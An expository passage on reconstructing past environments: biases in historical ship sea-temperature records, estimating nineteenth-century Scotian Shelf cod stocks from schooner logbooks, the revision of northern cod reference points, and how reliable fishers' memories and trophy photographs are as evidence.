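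Chan and Huybers inferred the method for some of these records. The sun warms the surface by day but has little effect several metres down, so a fleet whose readings barely change between day and night was probably using engine intakes. The US Navy's logs show this pattern and are also 0.43 °C too warm. Correcting one deck of them cuts the anomaly from 0.41 to 0.22 °C. The Royal Navy's logs are 0.31 °C too cold before 1940 and 0.25 °C too warm from 1941 to 1947, which suggests that the fleet changed its method.

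The wartime blackout may also have affected the readings. British ships apparently banned shining torches in exposed places, so sailors probably took their buckets inside, away from the wind, to read the thermometer at night. Before and after the war, bucket readings were about 0.20 °C colder at night than by day, but during the war they were 0.02 °C warmer. Removing the offsets between groups and using only daytime readings reduces the anomaly to 0.09 °C, which is within the range of natural variation in climate models. Chan and Huybers still want more evidence from the ships' records before they consider the matter settled.

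Sandford and Rayner have since removed most of the anomaly from the Met Office's dataset. The dataset has 200 versions, each based on slightly different assumptions about the biases, so that users can see how much the assumptions matter. In the previous release, every version with an assumed intake bias below 0.2 °C showed unusually warm seas during the war. Sandford and Rayner reviewed the older studies behind such low figures and found that very few were from before 1950, and that those few were small. In the new release, the assumed bias ranges from 0.2 to 0.5 °C, and the number of versions with a wartime warm anomaly falls from 106 to 31.

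This is a reasonable correction, but it doesn't independently confirm that the anomaly was false. Sandford and Rayner derived the new range from Chan and Huybers' estimate of how large the true anomaly could be, so much of the improvement follows from that choice.

### The cold decades after 1900

Comparing fleets with one another cannot reveal an error they all share, so researchers need evidence from outside the ships to find it. In *Early-twentieth-century cold bias in ocean surface temperature observations* (2024), Sippel, Kent and colleagues estimated the average global temperature twice, once using only land readings and once using only sea readings.

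Global temperature can be estimated from land readings alone because temperatures in different places are related, and climate models can show how. The team took simulations, which give a temperature for every place, and kept only the places that had real land readings in a given month, such as March 1905. It then fitted a formula that predicts the simulated global average from the simulated temperatures in those places, and put the real readings into the formula. It repeated this for every month from 1850 to 2020, and did the same with the sea readings.

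The two estimates agree closely for most of the 170 years, but between 1900 and 1930 the sea estimate is about 0.26 °C colder. The land estimate shows fairly steady warming from the mid-1880s to about 1940, while the sea estimate shows about 25 years of cooling and then a very fast recovery.

Sippel and colleagues found no natural explanation for the gap between land and sea temperatures. The eruption of Krakatoa in 1883 cooled the world, but in climate models its effect on the sea surface doesn't last for decades. None of 602 simulations produced a gap as large and long-lasting as the observed one. The team accepts that the models could all lack some unknown process that separates land from ocean temperatures.

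Other evidence depends on them much less. Along coastlines, where land and sea readings come from almost the same place, the sea cooled relative to the land in every region the team examined. Skeptical Science's *The HadSST4 Sea Surface Temperature dataset* had raised the same suspicion using coastal weather stations. Natural proxies such as corals show cooling in the western Atlantic but no general cooling of the tropical oceans. A global reconstruction from many kinds of proxies agrees with the land estimate but not the sea estimate.

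American sea temperatures from 1880 to 1919 are colder than those from any other source, and about half a degree colder than British ones. A plausible cause is that US instructions from 1906 required observers to leave the thermometer in the water on deck for at least three minutes before reading it, which gave the water time to cool.

The change from wood to canvas probably contributed as well. A poorly insulated bucket exaggerates the difference between day and night, so the size of that difference in old readings helps identify the type of bucket. Chan, Gebbie and Huybers (2025) use it to infer that sailors had mostly switched to canvas by the early 1900s, about two decades earlier than researchers had assumed. Under the straight-line assumption described above, about 68% of buckets were canvas in 1900. If the true share was close to 100%, about a third of the readings needed another 0.5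 °C of correction, and the average for 1900 was about 0.16 °C too cold. But the assumed share reaches 100% in 1920, so the timing of the switch cannot explain the gap in the 1920s.

Air temperatures taken at night on ships fit less well, because they were measured without buckets and also show a cold spell, although it ends around 1915. Part of the early dip may therefore be real, and Sippel and colleagues agree that eruptions and natural variation made some of these years cold. They attribute part of the gap to measurement bias in one passage, but most of it in their conclusion. "Most" seems reasonable given the evidence from the coasts and the proxies.

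### Does adjustment manufacture warming?

None of this changes the estimate of total warming since the late nineteenth century, because people usually calculate it by subtracting the average for 1850 to 1900 from the average for a recent decade, and the doubtful years lie between the two. The land estimate of warming up to 2011–2020 is 1.06 °C, and the sea estimate is 1.10 °C. But the oceans probably cooled less before 1910 and warmed less between 1901 and 1940 than the standard datasets show. Someone who used the sea readings for 1900 to 1930 as a baseline would therefore overstate the warming since then by about a quarter of a degree.

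Over the past century, adjusted sea temperatures show less warming than the raw ones, so the adjustments do not create the warming. According to Sippel and colleagues, the Met Office's adjustments raise temperatures for 1900 to 1940 by about 0.34 °C, which reduces the rise since then. Corrections to modern readings are smaller, since recent ship readings differ from those of nearby buoys by only about 0.1 °C.

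Removing the cold bias would reduce the warming further. A dataset that corrects sea readings using coastal weather stations has no cold spell after 1900. It raises raw early twentieth-century temperatures by about 0.70 °C, roughly twice as much as the Met Office does.

Some corrections increase the estimated warming. Restoring the missing tenths of a degree in Japanese records makes the Pacific appear to warm faster before 1941. Chan also cites a finding that biases in ship readings had hidden 0.064 °C of warming per decade between 2000 and 2014. One would expect corrections in both directions from people fixing separate faults, and the largest correction reduces the estimated long-term warming.

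### What the newest datasets do

The cold bias remains in some of the newest datasets. Chan, Kent and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the Right Sea Surface Temperature Dataset*, report that only two datasets correct for it specifically. COBE-SST3 (2025) adjusts air temperatures measured at sea to agree better with land temperatures between 1890 and 1950, then uses them to correct the sea temperatures. DCSST, first released in 2024 with a gap-filled version following in 2026, uses a simple physical model of how land and sea warm together to calibrate each against the other.

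HadSST.4.2, the Met Office's 2026 release, restores the Japanese tenths and reduces the wartime anomaly but has no specific correction for the cold decades. Sandford and Rayner deliberately keep it independent of land temperatures, which probably leaves its early twentieth-century seas too cold. But researchers could test the Japanese correction against land temperatures only because nobody had used those temperatures to make it, and Sippel and colleagues could find the cold bias only because the sea record was separate. If every dataset tied the sea to the land, an error in the land record would spread to the sea record and become much harder to find. It therefore seems sensible to maintain both kinds of dataset, as long as users know which kind they have.

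According to the guide to choosing a dataset, HadISST1, which the Met Office released in 2003, was still among the most cited sea temperature datasets in 2025. Many users may not know that it does not correct for ship biases after 1950 and therefore underestimates the warming since 2000.

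## Estimating past fish stocks from catch records

Catch records measure fish stocks less directly than a thermometer in a bucket of seawater measures sea temperature, because the size of a catch depends on how people fished as well as on how many fish there were. To estimate how many cod lived off Nova Scotia in 1852, researchers have to separate these two effects.

### Why landings alone mislead

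Landings, the weight of fish that boats bring ashore, can rise while a stock is shrinking. This happened with northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador. According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026), the breeding stock declined from the early 1960s to the late 1970s. The annual catch peaked in 1968, at 810,000 tonnes.

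Researchers correct for changes in fishing effort by using catch per unit effort, the number or weight of fish caught divided by the amount of fishing done. Suppose a port's ten sailing trawlers land 1,000 tonnes a year. Thirty years later, ten steam trawlers, each with four times the fishing power of a sailing trawler, land 2,000 tonnes a year. Landings have doubled but fishing power has quadrupled, so the catch per unit of fishing power has halved.

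In the late nineteenth century, British scientists argued over whether fishing could exhaust fish stocks. The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley thought that "probably all the great fisheries are inexhaustible", and test trawls in Scottish waters at first seemed to support him. Holm, Marboe and colleagues (2010), in *Marine Animal Populations*, recount how Walter Garstang reached the opposite conclusion in 1900, after reanalysing the tests and studying commercial trawlers from Grimsby. He found that bottom-living fish could no longer reproduce and grow fast enough to replace those caught.

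### The depletion model

If catch per unit effort falls as boats remove fish, the speed of the fall shows how large the stock was at the start. The simplest version of the model is:

catch rate = q × (starting stock − cumulative catch)

Here q is the share of the stock that one unit of effort catches, such as one boat fishing for one day. Suppose each boat catches 10 fish a day at first, and 8 a day after the fleet has taken 200 fish. The catch rate has dropped by 2 for 200 fish removed, so q is 2 / 200, or 0.01. The starting stock was therefore 10 / 0.01, or 1,000 fish. The catch rate fell by a fifth because the fleet had removed a fifth of the stock.

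The method needs a catch rate that falls noticeably, a consistent measure of effort, and a count of the total catch of all boats. Few fisheries before the twentieth century left records of all three.

### What the schooner captains wrote down

Rosenberg, Bolster and colleagues (2005), in *The history of ocean resources*, used the logs of cod schooners from Beverly, Massachusetts, to estimate the cod stock of the Scotian Shelf, a group of fishing banks south of Nova Scotia. The logs from 1852 to 1859 are nearly complete. Captains recorded their position and catch each day, even when the catch was poor. On one such day in August 1854, the crew of the *Belle* caught only nine fish.

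The captains also noted the vessels they had "spoken", or met and talked to at sea, often with each vessel's home port and rough catch so far. The *Belle*'s log for one day that month lists the *Mechanic* of Beverly with 7,000 fish and the *Pulaski* of Manchester with 1,000.

Alexander, Leavenworth and colleagues, in *Gulf of Maine cod in 1861*, explain that the logs survive because Congress, from 1852, required captains to hand them to customs inspectors before collecting a federal bounty for cod fishing. More than 1,500 logs from New England ports remain in archives, but few date from before 1852 or after 1866, when the bounty ended.

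The subsidy depended on the size of the vessel and not on its catch, so it gave captains no reason to misreport the catch. Each fisherman's pay depended on the number of fish he caught, while the merchant bought the dried fish by weight, so neither would have readily accepted a false count. If the logs of two ships that met at sea both survive, historians can compare them. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that captains had no incentive to falsify their records, which seems fair for a ship's own catch. The figures for other ships are second-hand, and the team did not rely on them for its total.

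### From catch rates to 1.26 million tonnes

The team divided the number of cod caught on each trip by the days spent fishing and by the ship's registered tonnage. This catch rate fell by more than half between 1852 and 1859.

To estimate the total catch, the team added the catch logged by 236 Beverly vessels that fished only on the Shelf to a quarter of the catch from 90 that spent part of the season there. It then added an estimate for 1,313 vessels from other ports that had been hailed at sea, assuming that three-quarters of them fished the Shelf all season and caught as many fish as a typical Beverly vessel.

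Over eight years, births and natural deaths also matter. The team assumed that about a fifth of the cod died naturally each year and that, without fishing, recruitment (the arrival of young fish in the stock) would replace them. If a fleet takes 100 fish, about 20 of them would have died within the year anyway. Young fish keep arriving at the usual rate, so the stock is only 80 fish short after one year and 64 short after two. The full model therefore gives older catches less weight when it adds them up.

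This produced a starting number of fish. The team worked out the average weight of a cod in 1852 from the merchants' dried weights, then multiplied the two figures to get 1.26 million tonnes.

Rosenberg and colleagues plot a confidence interval around this figure but do not give its limits in the text. Their tests of the assumptions are more informative:

| Change in assumption | Estimate for 1852 (tonnes) |
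|---|---|
| None | 1,260,000 |
| Leave out vessels that fished the Shelf part-time | 1,256,000 |
| Raise natural mortality from 0.2 to 0.3 | 947,000 |
| Set recruitment 25% above natural mortality | about 930,000 |
| Set recruitment 25% below natural mortality | about 1,940,000 |

The part-time vessels hardly affect the estimate, but natural mortality and recruitment affect it a lot, and nobody measured either in the 1850s. The conventional natural mortality figure of 0.2 corresponds to about 18% of the fish dying each year. That figure proved far too low for cod on the eastern Shelf after the fishery closed in 1993. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Management Strategies for Recovery of Atlantic Cod Stocks* (2005) estimates that 40 to 65% of those cod died each year, presumably from causes other than fishing.

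The conversion from dried to live weight adds more uncertainty. Rosenberg and colleagues used a multiplier that Canadian scientists had measured in the 1950s, which Alexander and colleagues give as 4.9. Multipliers in historical sources range from 2.2 to 6.1, depending on the size of the fish, the salt and the climate. Alexander and colleagues calculate an average of 3.9, which would lower the 1852 estimate to about 1.0 million tonnes.

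### Testing the assumptions

The depletion model can also fail in ways these tests do not cover. In the example above, the stock started at 1,000 fish and boats recorded a catch of 200. The next table shows what the model would estimate if the true starting stock were still 1,000 but something else had changed the second catch rate.

| What happens | Second catch rate | Estimated starting stock |
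|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 8 | 1,000 |
| 100 fish swim in | 9 | 2,000 |
| 100 fish swim out | 7 | 667 |
| Better gear raises catches by a tenth | 8.8 | 1,667 |
| A rival fleet takes another 200 fish, unrecorded | 6 | 500 |
| Boats seek out the remaining shoals | 9.5 | 4,000 |

Cod cross management boundaries. Fisheries and Oceans Canada reports that some cod from the Gulf of St Lawrence spend the winter on the eastern Shelf. From 1986 to 1992, they made up between 2,000 and 9,000 tonnes of the annual catch in one part of it. The schooners fished from April to November, so they probably missed most of these cod. A migration that repeats every year also distorts the estimate less than one that changes during the study, because it affects the first and last catch rates alike.

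Some Beverly captains tried new gear as catches fell. In May 1859 the *Dorado* set 1,000 hooks on long lines and caught 130 cod, whereas the eight men of the *Betsy & Eliza* had landed more than 1,000 in a single day with handlines in 1852. Because the team measured effort in days and tonnage, extra hooks would inflate both the later catch rates and the estimate of the original stock. The effect is probably small, since most of the fleet still used handlines until the early 1860s.

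Rival fleets are a bigger concern. Most of the spoken vessels left no logs, but they took roughly four-fifths of the catch in the model if they fished as the team assumed. The estimate of the original stock is proportional to the total catch, so a mistake about these vessels' catch would make the estimate wrong too. The team traced 571 of them in registers and newspapers, and they averaged 81 tons, compared with 78 for the Beverly ships. The similar sizes make similar catches plausible but don't prove them. The team also left out Nova Scotia's inshore boats because it knew of no comparable records for them, which makes the estimate too low.

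The skippers' skill at finding fish biases the estimate the other way. They knew that a crowd of anchored schooners was a good sign of cod, and they exchanged news of catches when they met, so they could have kept their catch rates up for some time as the stock shrank. Some also left the Shelf, where Beverly vessels spent close to 90% of their fishing time until 1857 but only 60% in 1859. If the least successful captains left first, the average catch rate of those who stayed would understate the decline.

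It is hard to tell which of these errors was largest, so 1.26 million tonnes is best read as somewhere around a million. A separate estimate of 1.15 million tonnes supports that reading. Other researchers used late twentieth-century data on cod productivity to calculate how much cod the Shelf could sustain without fishing.

### The Shelf since then

Rosenberg and colleagues compare their estimate with a modern total of less than 50,000 tonnes, about 4% of the 1852 figure. The modern total covers a larger area and includes young fish, which the schooners' hooks rarely caught, so the comparison if anything understates the decline. Even if the true figure for 1852 were half the estimate, the modern total would be about 8% of it. Adult cod came to only about 3,000 tonnes in 2002, less than half of what 43 Beverly schooners brought home in 1855.

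Many people argued that managers should consider New England stocks fully rebuilt once they returned to 1980s levels. On the nearby Scotian Shelf, the 1980s peak was nearly 300,000 tonnes, about a quarter of the estimate for 1852. This is shifting baseline syndrome, and a lot of money depends on it because a lower target allows boats to return sooner.

The 1852 figure may not be a sensible target either. Boats had fished the area since at least 1539, so the stock was not untouched by 1852. Cod on the eastern Shelf also kept declining for at least a decade after the 1993 closure, and Fisheries and Oceans Canada warned that ocean conditions might prevent a recovery indefinitely.

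### Records without a measure of effort

The same kind of logbook does not always support a depletion model. Alexander and colleagues studied the Gulf of Maine, where many fishermen also farmed. The bounty rewarded owners for running large schooners, and crews could stop fishing once they had earned enough. A schooner's catch per ton therefore reflected how much its crew wanted to work as well as how many cod there were. The team decided it could not calculate catch per unit effort or estimate the whole stock.

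In 1861, 220 small sailing vessels from one customs district, Frenchman's Bay, caught an estimated 9,700 to 12,100 tonnes of cod, depending on the weight conversion. Commercial boats in the entire Gulf of Maine landed about 4,000 tonnes in 2007. Modern catch limits may explain part of the difference, but the 1861 figure shows that boats with simple gear could once make a large catch in inshore waters.

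Market records usually have the same gap. The ecologist Jeremy Jackson used eighteenth-century British imperial trade statistics to count turtles taken in the Caribbean. Holm and colleagues report that he found hundreds of thousands were killed in a single year, which implied a very different sea from the one biologists began to describe systematically in the 1950s.

The number of animals killed gives a minimum for the living population, and a long run of such counts gives a higher one. Suppose hunters kill 100,000 turtles every year for decades without reducing the population, and the turtles can replace at most 5% of their number each year. The population must then be at least 2 million. This estimate requires a replacement rate from biological research, since the catch records don't provide one. It also assumes that the population isn't shrinking, but catches can stay steady for a long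 time while it does.

Restaurant menus, such as those from Hawaii, contain even less information about quantity. They can show when a fish was common enough to sell and when restaurants stopped serving it, but a chef may drop a fish because fashions change rather than because it has become scarce.

### A longer series and a lower limit

Extending a record backwards can also lower the standard for a healthy stock, as it did for Canada's northern cod. The stock fell by over 90% in the early 1990s, and the government imposed a moratorium in 1992, though limited inshore fishing continued in most years. Under Canadian policy, a stock below its limit reference point is in the "Critical Zone", where it is suffering serious harm. Between that limit and a second, higher line it is in the "Cautious Zone", and above the higher line it is in the "Healthy Zone".

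From 2010, the limit for northern cod was the average spawning stock (the total weight of fish old enough to breed) in the 1980s, the last period with reasonable numbers of young fish. The computer model scientists used from 2016 began in 1983, so it covered little of the period before the collapse.

In October 2023, scientists extended the model back to 1954 with old landings figures, records of the ages of fish caught and returns from tagged fish. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern (2J3KL) Atlantic Cod Assessment Framework* (2024) notes that earlier assessments had used the landings and age data back to 1962, but scientists dropped them when they changed methods.

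The review also replaced the 1980s average with 40% of the stock size that would give the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch people could take year after year. The next table gives the estimated spawning stock and its ratio to the limit. Dividing the stock by the ratio gives the limit.

| Assessment | Spawning stock (tonnes) | Ratio to limit | Implied limit (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, old method | 411,000 | 0.52 | 790,000 |
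| 2021, new method | 368,000 | 1.16 | 317,000 |
| 2024 | 342,000 | 1.24 | 276,000 |
| 2026 | 542,000 | 2.28 | 238,000 |

For 2021, the new method gave slightly fewer fish, yet the stock moved from well inside the Critical Zone to the Cautious Zone. Fisheries and Oceans Canada says the stock changed zones because the limit was lower, not because there were more cod. Its *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2024* (2024) describes the old limit as roughly 40% higher than the new one, but the 2021 figures imply that it was about two and a half times as high.

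There was a reasonable case for the revision. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Evaluation of the biomass limit reference point for Northern Cod* (2019) records that the scientists who set the old limit had expected to revisit it when they had more data. National policy calls for the longest possible data series. The new limit also accounts for how well fish survive and grow after they join the stock, while the old one was based only on the supply of young fish. FFAW-Unifor, the fishers' union, welcomed the revision in *Turning the Tide* (2023) and said it had pressed for changes for several years. In *New Science for Depleted Northern Cod Stock Highlights Importance of Evidence-based Management* (2023), Oceans North, a conservation group that attended the review, also supported updating the model.

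One of the strongest criticisms came from inside the department, from the lead author of the work on the new model. In *Extending the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Assessment Model*, Regular (2025) accepted the longer series but recommended setting the limit at the spawning stock that produces half the maximum number of young fish. When he varied the assumptions about natural mortality, this recruitment-based limit changed by 48,000 tonnes, while the limit based on sustainable yield changed by about 260,000 tonnes, nearly the size of the limit itself.

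The adopted limit also tends to fall when more cod die of natural causes, because the model then calculates that the sea can support a smaller stock. This may be realistic if the sea has changed permanently, but it means that the cod's official status can improve when fewer of them survive. Alexander and colleagues had similarly warned that rebuilding targets based on recent productivity may keep falling as a stock is depleted.

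The government lifted the moratorium in 2024 because the stock had left the Critical Zone under the new limit. It authorised the removal of 21,317 tonnes in the first season, including recreational and Indigenous fishing. The March 2024 assessment had estimated a 22% chance that the stock was still in the Critical Zone. It also found that the stock was more likely to shrink than grow over the next three years, even with no fishing.

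That forecast has been too pessimistic so far. The 2026 assessment estimates that the spawning stock grew by about 60% in two years, as natural mortality fell and capelin, the small fish that cod eat, became more plentiful. Some caution is still sensible, because recent tag returns conflicted with the surveys and catches, and scientists therefore excluded all tagging data since 2020. Estimates for recent years have also changed a lot. The 2024 assessment put the 2022 stock at 462,000 tonnes, and the 2026 assessment puts it at 284,000.

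The 2026 assessment gives a 70% probability that the stock is in the Healthy Zone, which begins at twice the limit. In June the government raised the commercial quota from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes. In *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026), Fisheries and Oceans Canada gave the stock's healthy status, its first since 1992, as one reason for the increase. The campaign group Oceana Canada replied in *Northern Cod and Capelin Quota Decisions Prioritize Short-term Gains Over Long-term Abundance* (2026) that the department was overstating the recovery by "shifting rebuilding benchmarks".

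Oceana Canada has a point about the benchmarks, although the growth since 2024 appears to be real. The 2026 stock would be at 1.7 times the limit implied for 2021 under the new method, in the Cautious Zone, but at about 0.7 times the old limit, still in the Critical Zone. The department acknowledges that the stock's apparent status has improved "more than is supported by changes in absolute biomass alone".

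Anyone can check this because the department published results from both methods for 2021. The 2024 and 2026 assessments rate the stock only against the new limit. Adding one line a year giving the stock's size as a share of the 1980s average would let readers tell growth in the stock from a fall in the limit.

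## What fishers remember about earlier catches

Few fisheries have estimates going back as far as northern cod's, which now start in 1954, and in many no one kept logbooks. Often only the people who worked in such a fishery know what it was once like, so researchers interview them.

### Three generations in the Gulf of California

In *Rapidly shifting environmental baselines among fishers of the Gulf of California*, Sáenz-Arroyo, Roberts and colleagues (2005) surveyed 108 fishers (40 young, 34 middle-aged and 34 old) in 11 communities on Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had declined steeply over 60 years. The team asked them which species and fishing sites had once been abundant or productive but were now depleted, and how many Gulf grouper, a large reef fish, they had caught on their best day ever.

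Old fishers named five times as many depleted species as young fishers did, and four times as many depleted sites. They had caught up to 25 times as many grouper on their best days as young fishers had on theirs. Few young fishers realised that large species had ever been common or nearshore sites productive.

These interviews are evidence about past stocks because the old fishers describe a richer sea. They are also evidence that baselines shift, because young fishers on the same coast don't count the earlier losses. Both uses depend on the old fishers being right. If the old fishers were merely nostalgic, the gap between generations would not be evidence of what the young had failed to learn.

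Separate evidence from the upper Gulf suggests that such memories are broadly right. *Shifting environmental and cognitive baselines in the upper Gulf of California* (Lozano-Montes, Pitcher and Haggan, 2008) drew on interviews with 49 fishers, whose accounts implied that fishery resources had declined by at least 60% in 50 years. For several species, the abundances they remembered correlated closely with stock assessments and landings.

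Some of the gap between generations would appear even if every fisher had a perfect memory. If one species collapses every five years, a fisher with 50 years' experience has seen ten collapses, five times as many as a fisher with ten years' experience. Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues found no sign that younger generations had experienced a slower rate of loss, which is consistent with each fisher listing only the losses of his own career.

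A longer career also gives a fisher more chances of an exceptional day, but this cannot explain most of a 25-fold difference. If daily catches follow an exponential distribution, with many small catches and a few large ones, the expected best daily catch in *n* days is roughly the average catch multiplied by (ln *n* + 0.58). That is 8.2 times the average for 2,000 days of fishing and 9.8 times for 10,000 days, so fishing for five times as long raises the expected best catch by only about 20%.

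Fishers who name few depleted species may know as much as those who name many. *Fishers' Perceptions of Fishing Dynamics and Socio-environmental Threats in Coastal Protected Areas*, a 2026 paper on Brazil, cautions that people with the same knowledge may interpret a change differently. Fishers' beliefs about particular species are better evidence of what they know. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* reports that in Arraial do Cabo, also in Brazil, 73% of older fishers who haul nets from the beach considered a certain shark overexploited, while beginners thought it was naturally rare there. It also found that experienced line fishers named 10.5 overexploited species on average and beginners named 2.0.

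### Exceptional days and typical days

The most direct test of a fisher's memory is to compare it with a logbook from the time. Thurstan, Buckley and colleagues did this in Queensland, Australia, in *Setting the Record Straight*. They asked about 250 fishers to recall good, typical and poor daily catches from different parts of their careers, using events such as the purchase of a new boat to help date them. The team asked for records only at the end, so that nobody could look up the answers beforehand. It obtained usable logbooks for 74 fishers, some going back to the 1960s.

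The team ranked each remembered catch against that fisher's recorded catches from about the same time. On average, a remembered "good" catch was larger than 89% of the recorded ones, and a "poor" catch was larger than 18%. Neither figure changed significantly as memories got older.

Fishers remembered typical days less accurately. For the past year, the typical catch they recalled was about 11% above the mean of their records, which could be due to chance, and 36% above the median (the middle value). A few huge hauls raise the mean above the median. For example, catches of 10, 10, 20, 30 and 130 kg have a median of 20 kg and a mean of 40 kg. The team suggests that memories of high catches influence what fishers recall as typical.

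The overestimate relative to the mean also grew by 0.65 percentage points with each year that passed. If a fisher's true average stayed at 100 kg for thirty years, he would report about 111 kg for last year and 130 kg for thirty years ago, a false decline of 15%. That error could seriously distort the estimated decline of a stock that had lost a fifth of its fish, but it would matter much less for one that had lost 60%.

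Thurstan and colleagues say their results support the existence of shifting baseline syndrome. This is doubtful, because fishers who had forgotten how good the fishing used to be would underestimate old catches, but these fishers overestimated them. The results fit better with the idea that a baseline is lost between generations, when older people do not pass on what they know.

The result for good days is also weaker than it looks, because the team measured errors about typical days as percentages but judged good days only by rank, which can hide a large exaggeration. Suppose the best tenth of a fisher's days brought in between 100 and 300 kg. He could remember a good day as 110 or 250 kg, and either answer would fall in the top tenth. Fishers also differed in how they used words like "poor", and some catches they called "poor" were above the middle of their own records. The team suggests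 telling people in advance what counts as a good day, such as one in the top 10%.

Fishers can also underestimate past catches. Researchers in Brazil compared the memories of nearly 400 fishers with records of more than 640,000 fishing trips. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Fishers’ Knowledge Can Help Communities and Governments Conserve Tropical Fisheries* (2024), individual answers varied widely, but the average across a fishery was only slightly below the recorded catch. A researcher quoted in Mongabay's *Fishers memories on par with scientific data on historic catches* (2024) concluded that "on average, people’s memory is really reliable". Averaging cancels individual errors but not shared ones, such as the exaggeration in Queensland, so it seems unwise to correct memories from one fishery using an error measured in another.

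Fishers can also be wrong about the size of their catches but right about the trend. O'Donnell, Molloy and Vincent (2012), in *Comparing fisher interviews, logbooks, and catch landings estimates of extraction rates*, studied seahorse fishers in the Philippines. The "typical" catch per unit effort that fishers gave in interviews was far higher than that calculated from their logbooks or from observed landings. Yet none of the three sources showed a trend between 1996 and 2007.

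The way researchers phrase the question also affects the answer. *Reporting time period matters*, a study of fishers in Thailand, found that annual estimates were higher for those who reported their catch per haul or per day than for those who reported over longer periods. One likely reason is that multiplying a typical day's catch by the number of days at sea ignores days when the catch was poor or nil. In Queensland, counting days with no catch raised the overestimate of typical catches by another 12%.

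Exaggeration can also hide a decline, as it did among sport anglers in Alberta, Canada. Sullivan's *Exaggeration of Walleye Catches by Alberta Anglers* compared anglers' reports with test fishing at 22 walleye fisheries. The ratio of protected to legal-size walleye was 2.2 times as high in the reports as in the test catches, and anglers exaggerated more where fish were scarcer. The anglers were reporting current catches rather than recalling old ones, but the results show why researchers cannot assume that exaggeration stays constant as a stock shrinks.

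The *Best Catch Assessment (BECAA) Handbook* (Jones, 2026) explains a now-standard method for reconstructing change from fishers' memories of their best catches and largest fish where other data are lacking. The evidence so far suggests that this method should detect large declines but is less reliable for small differences between decades.

### Turning anecdotes into numbers

Many accounts of past abundance contain no numbers. An explorer might write only that a bay was "full of turtles". Researchers code such remarks by scoring them on a scale, such as 1 for rare, 2 for common and 3 for abundant. They can then compare average scores between periods.

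Coding anecdotes by abundance works only if different readers give the same anecdote similar scores. In *Gaining Perspective on What We've Lost*, Al-Abdulrazzak, Naidoo and colleagues (2012) recruited 50 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to code anecdotes from historical narratives by how abundant each species seemed. The recruits' answers were generally consistent.

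Some agreement between coders is luck. Two people choosing at random on a three-point scale would agree a third of the time. One common measure of reliability, Cohen's kappa, allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders agree on 80% of anecdotes, kappa is (0.80 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.70.

The explorer may have exaggerated, so agreement does not prove accuracy here, just as it did not among the volunteers who transcribed logbooks. Thurstan's review of historical ecology recommends asking whether a writer saw the thing first-hand and had a reason to misrepresent it, and whether independent sources confirm it.

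Researchers can code interviews in much the same way. *Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California* converts fishers' ratings of abundance into a numerical series for each species group, starting in 1950. It uses fuzzy logic, which allows a rating to belong partly to two categories, such as medium and high. The results suggest a general decline, and older fishers tended to report a larger fall since 1970 than younger ones. Because they all judged change from the same date, this gap is harder to attribute to the length of their careers.

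A shifted baseline can change how fishers use a rating scale. An older fisher may call a stock "medium" that a younger one calls "high", because the younger one has never seen more fish. Researchers who average the two ratings without recording the fishers' ages would confuse changes in the stock with changes in who was answering.

### The trophy board at Key West

Photographs don't rely on memory because they date from the day of the catch. The ecologist Loren McClenachan found hundreds of pictures of passengers from sport-fishing boats in the county library at Key West, Florida. Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Historical Photographs Expose Decline in Florida's Reef Fish, New Scripps Study Finds* describes the passengers posing beside a hanging board used to determine the largest "trophy fish".

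In *Documenting Loss of Large Trophy Fish from the Florida Keys*, McClenachan estimated the sizes of 13 groups of reef fish in photographs taken from 1956 to 2007. Their average weight fell 88%, from 19.9 to 2.3 kg, and the mix of species changed substantially.

The board was for the largest fish, so the photographs cannot show the average size or number of fish on the reef. They can still show a trend in trophies if people kept choosing fish for the board in the same way. Changes in fishing rules could break this assumption. If a new law required anglers to release a large species, that species would disappear from the board even if it was becoming more common.

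The reef was already depleted when the earliest photographs were taken. According to Practical Fishkeeping's *Old photographs show decline in predatory fish stocks*, reef sharks had been declining since the 1930s and 1940s, and commercial boats had caught large groupers since the 1880s. The price of a trip stayed between $40 and $48 (in 2007 dollars) for more than 50 years, even as the fish got smaller. Customers may have come to see small fish as normal, though many presumably also came for a day at sea.

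### The inshore cod fishers of Newfoundland

Fishers and scientists can disagree about the present as well as the past. *Perceptions of trends in Seychelles artisanal trap fisheries* (Daw, Robinson and Graham, 2011) compared fishers' perceptions with catch records and underwater counts, and found that the three showed different trends. The paper notes that interviews and conventional data both depend on assumptions that could have produced the difference.

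The best-known dispute of this kind concerns northern cod, the Canadian stock whose limit was later revised. In the usual account, inshore fishers in Newfoundland complained during the 1980s that cod were getting scarcer and smaller, while official assessments remained more optimistic until shortly before the 1992 moratorium. Pedretti (2022), in *Historical ecology of semi-enclosed coastal embayments*, writes that overfishing and the arrival of trawlers cut Newfoundland's cod to less than 3% of what they had been between the 1500s and the 1800s.

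Inshore fishers, often using fixed traps, relied on cod migrating to the coast each summer, so they would soon notice if fewer arrived. Offshore trawlers, like the Beverly schooners, could follow the remaining shoals, so an assessment that relied heavily on trawler catch rates would miss much of the decline. Research surveys sample the whole area instead of seeking out fish, but a few hauls through dense shoals can distort their results.

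Suppose a cod stock of 100,000 tonnes normally sends 20,000 tonnes to the coast each summer. The stock then halves and retreats offshore, and only 2,000 tonnes reach the coast. Inshore fishers see a 90% drop, while trawlers working among the remaining shoals may see almost no change. A good survey of the whole area would show the true fall of 50%. But if cold water kept most of the cod offshore one summer, inshore fishers would see the same 90% drop even though the stock hadn't changed, and they could learn this only from the survey.

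The inshore fishers were right about the direction of change. But people remember their warnings because the collapse followed, and are less likely to remember complaints that proved unfounded. The case is therefore a good reason to investigate such warnings, but it can't show how often they are correct.

### Consent and control

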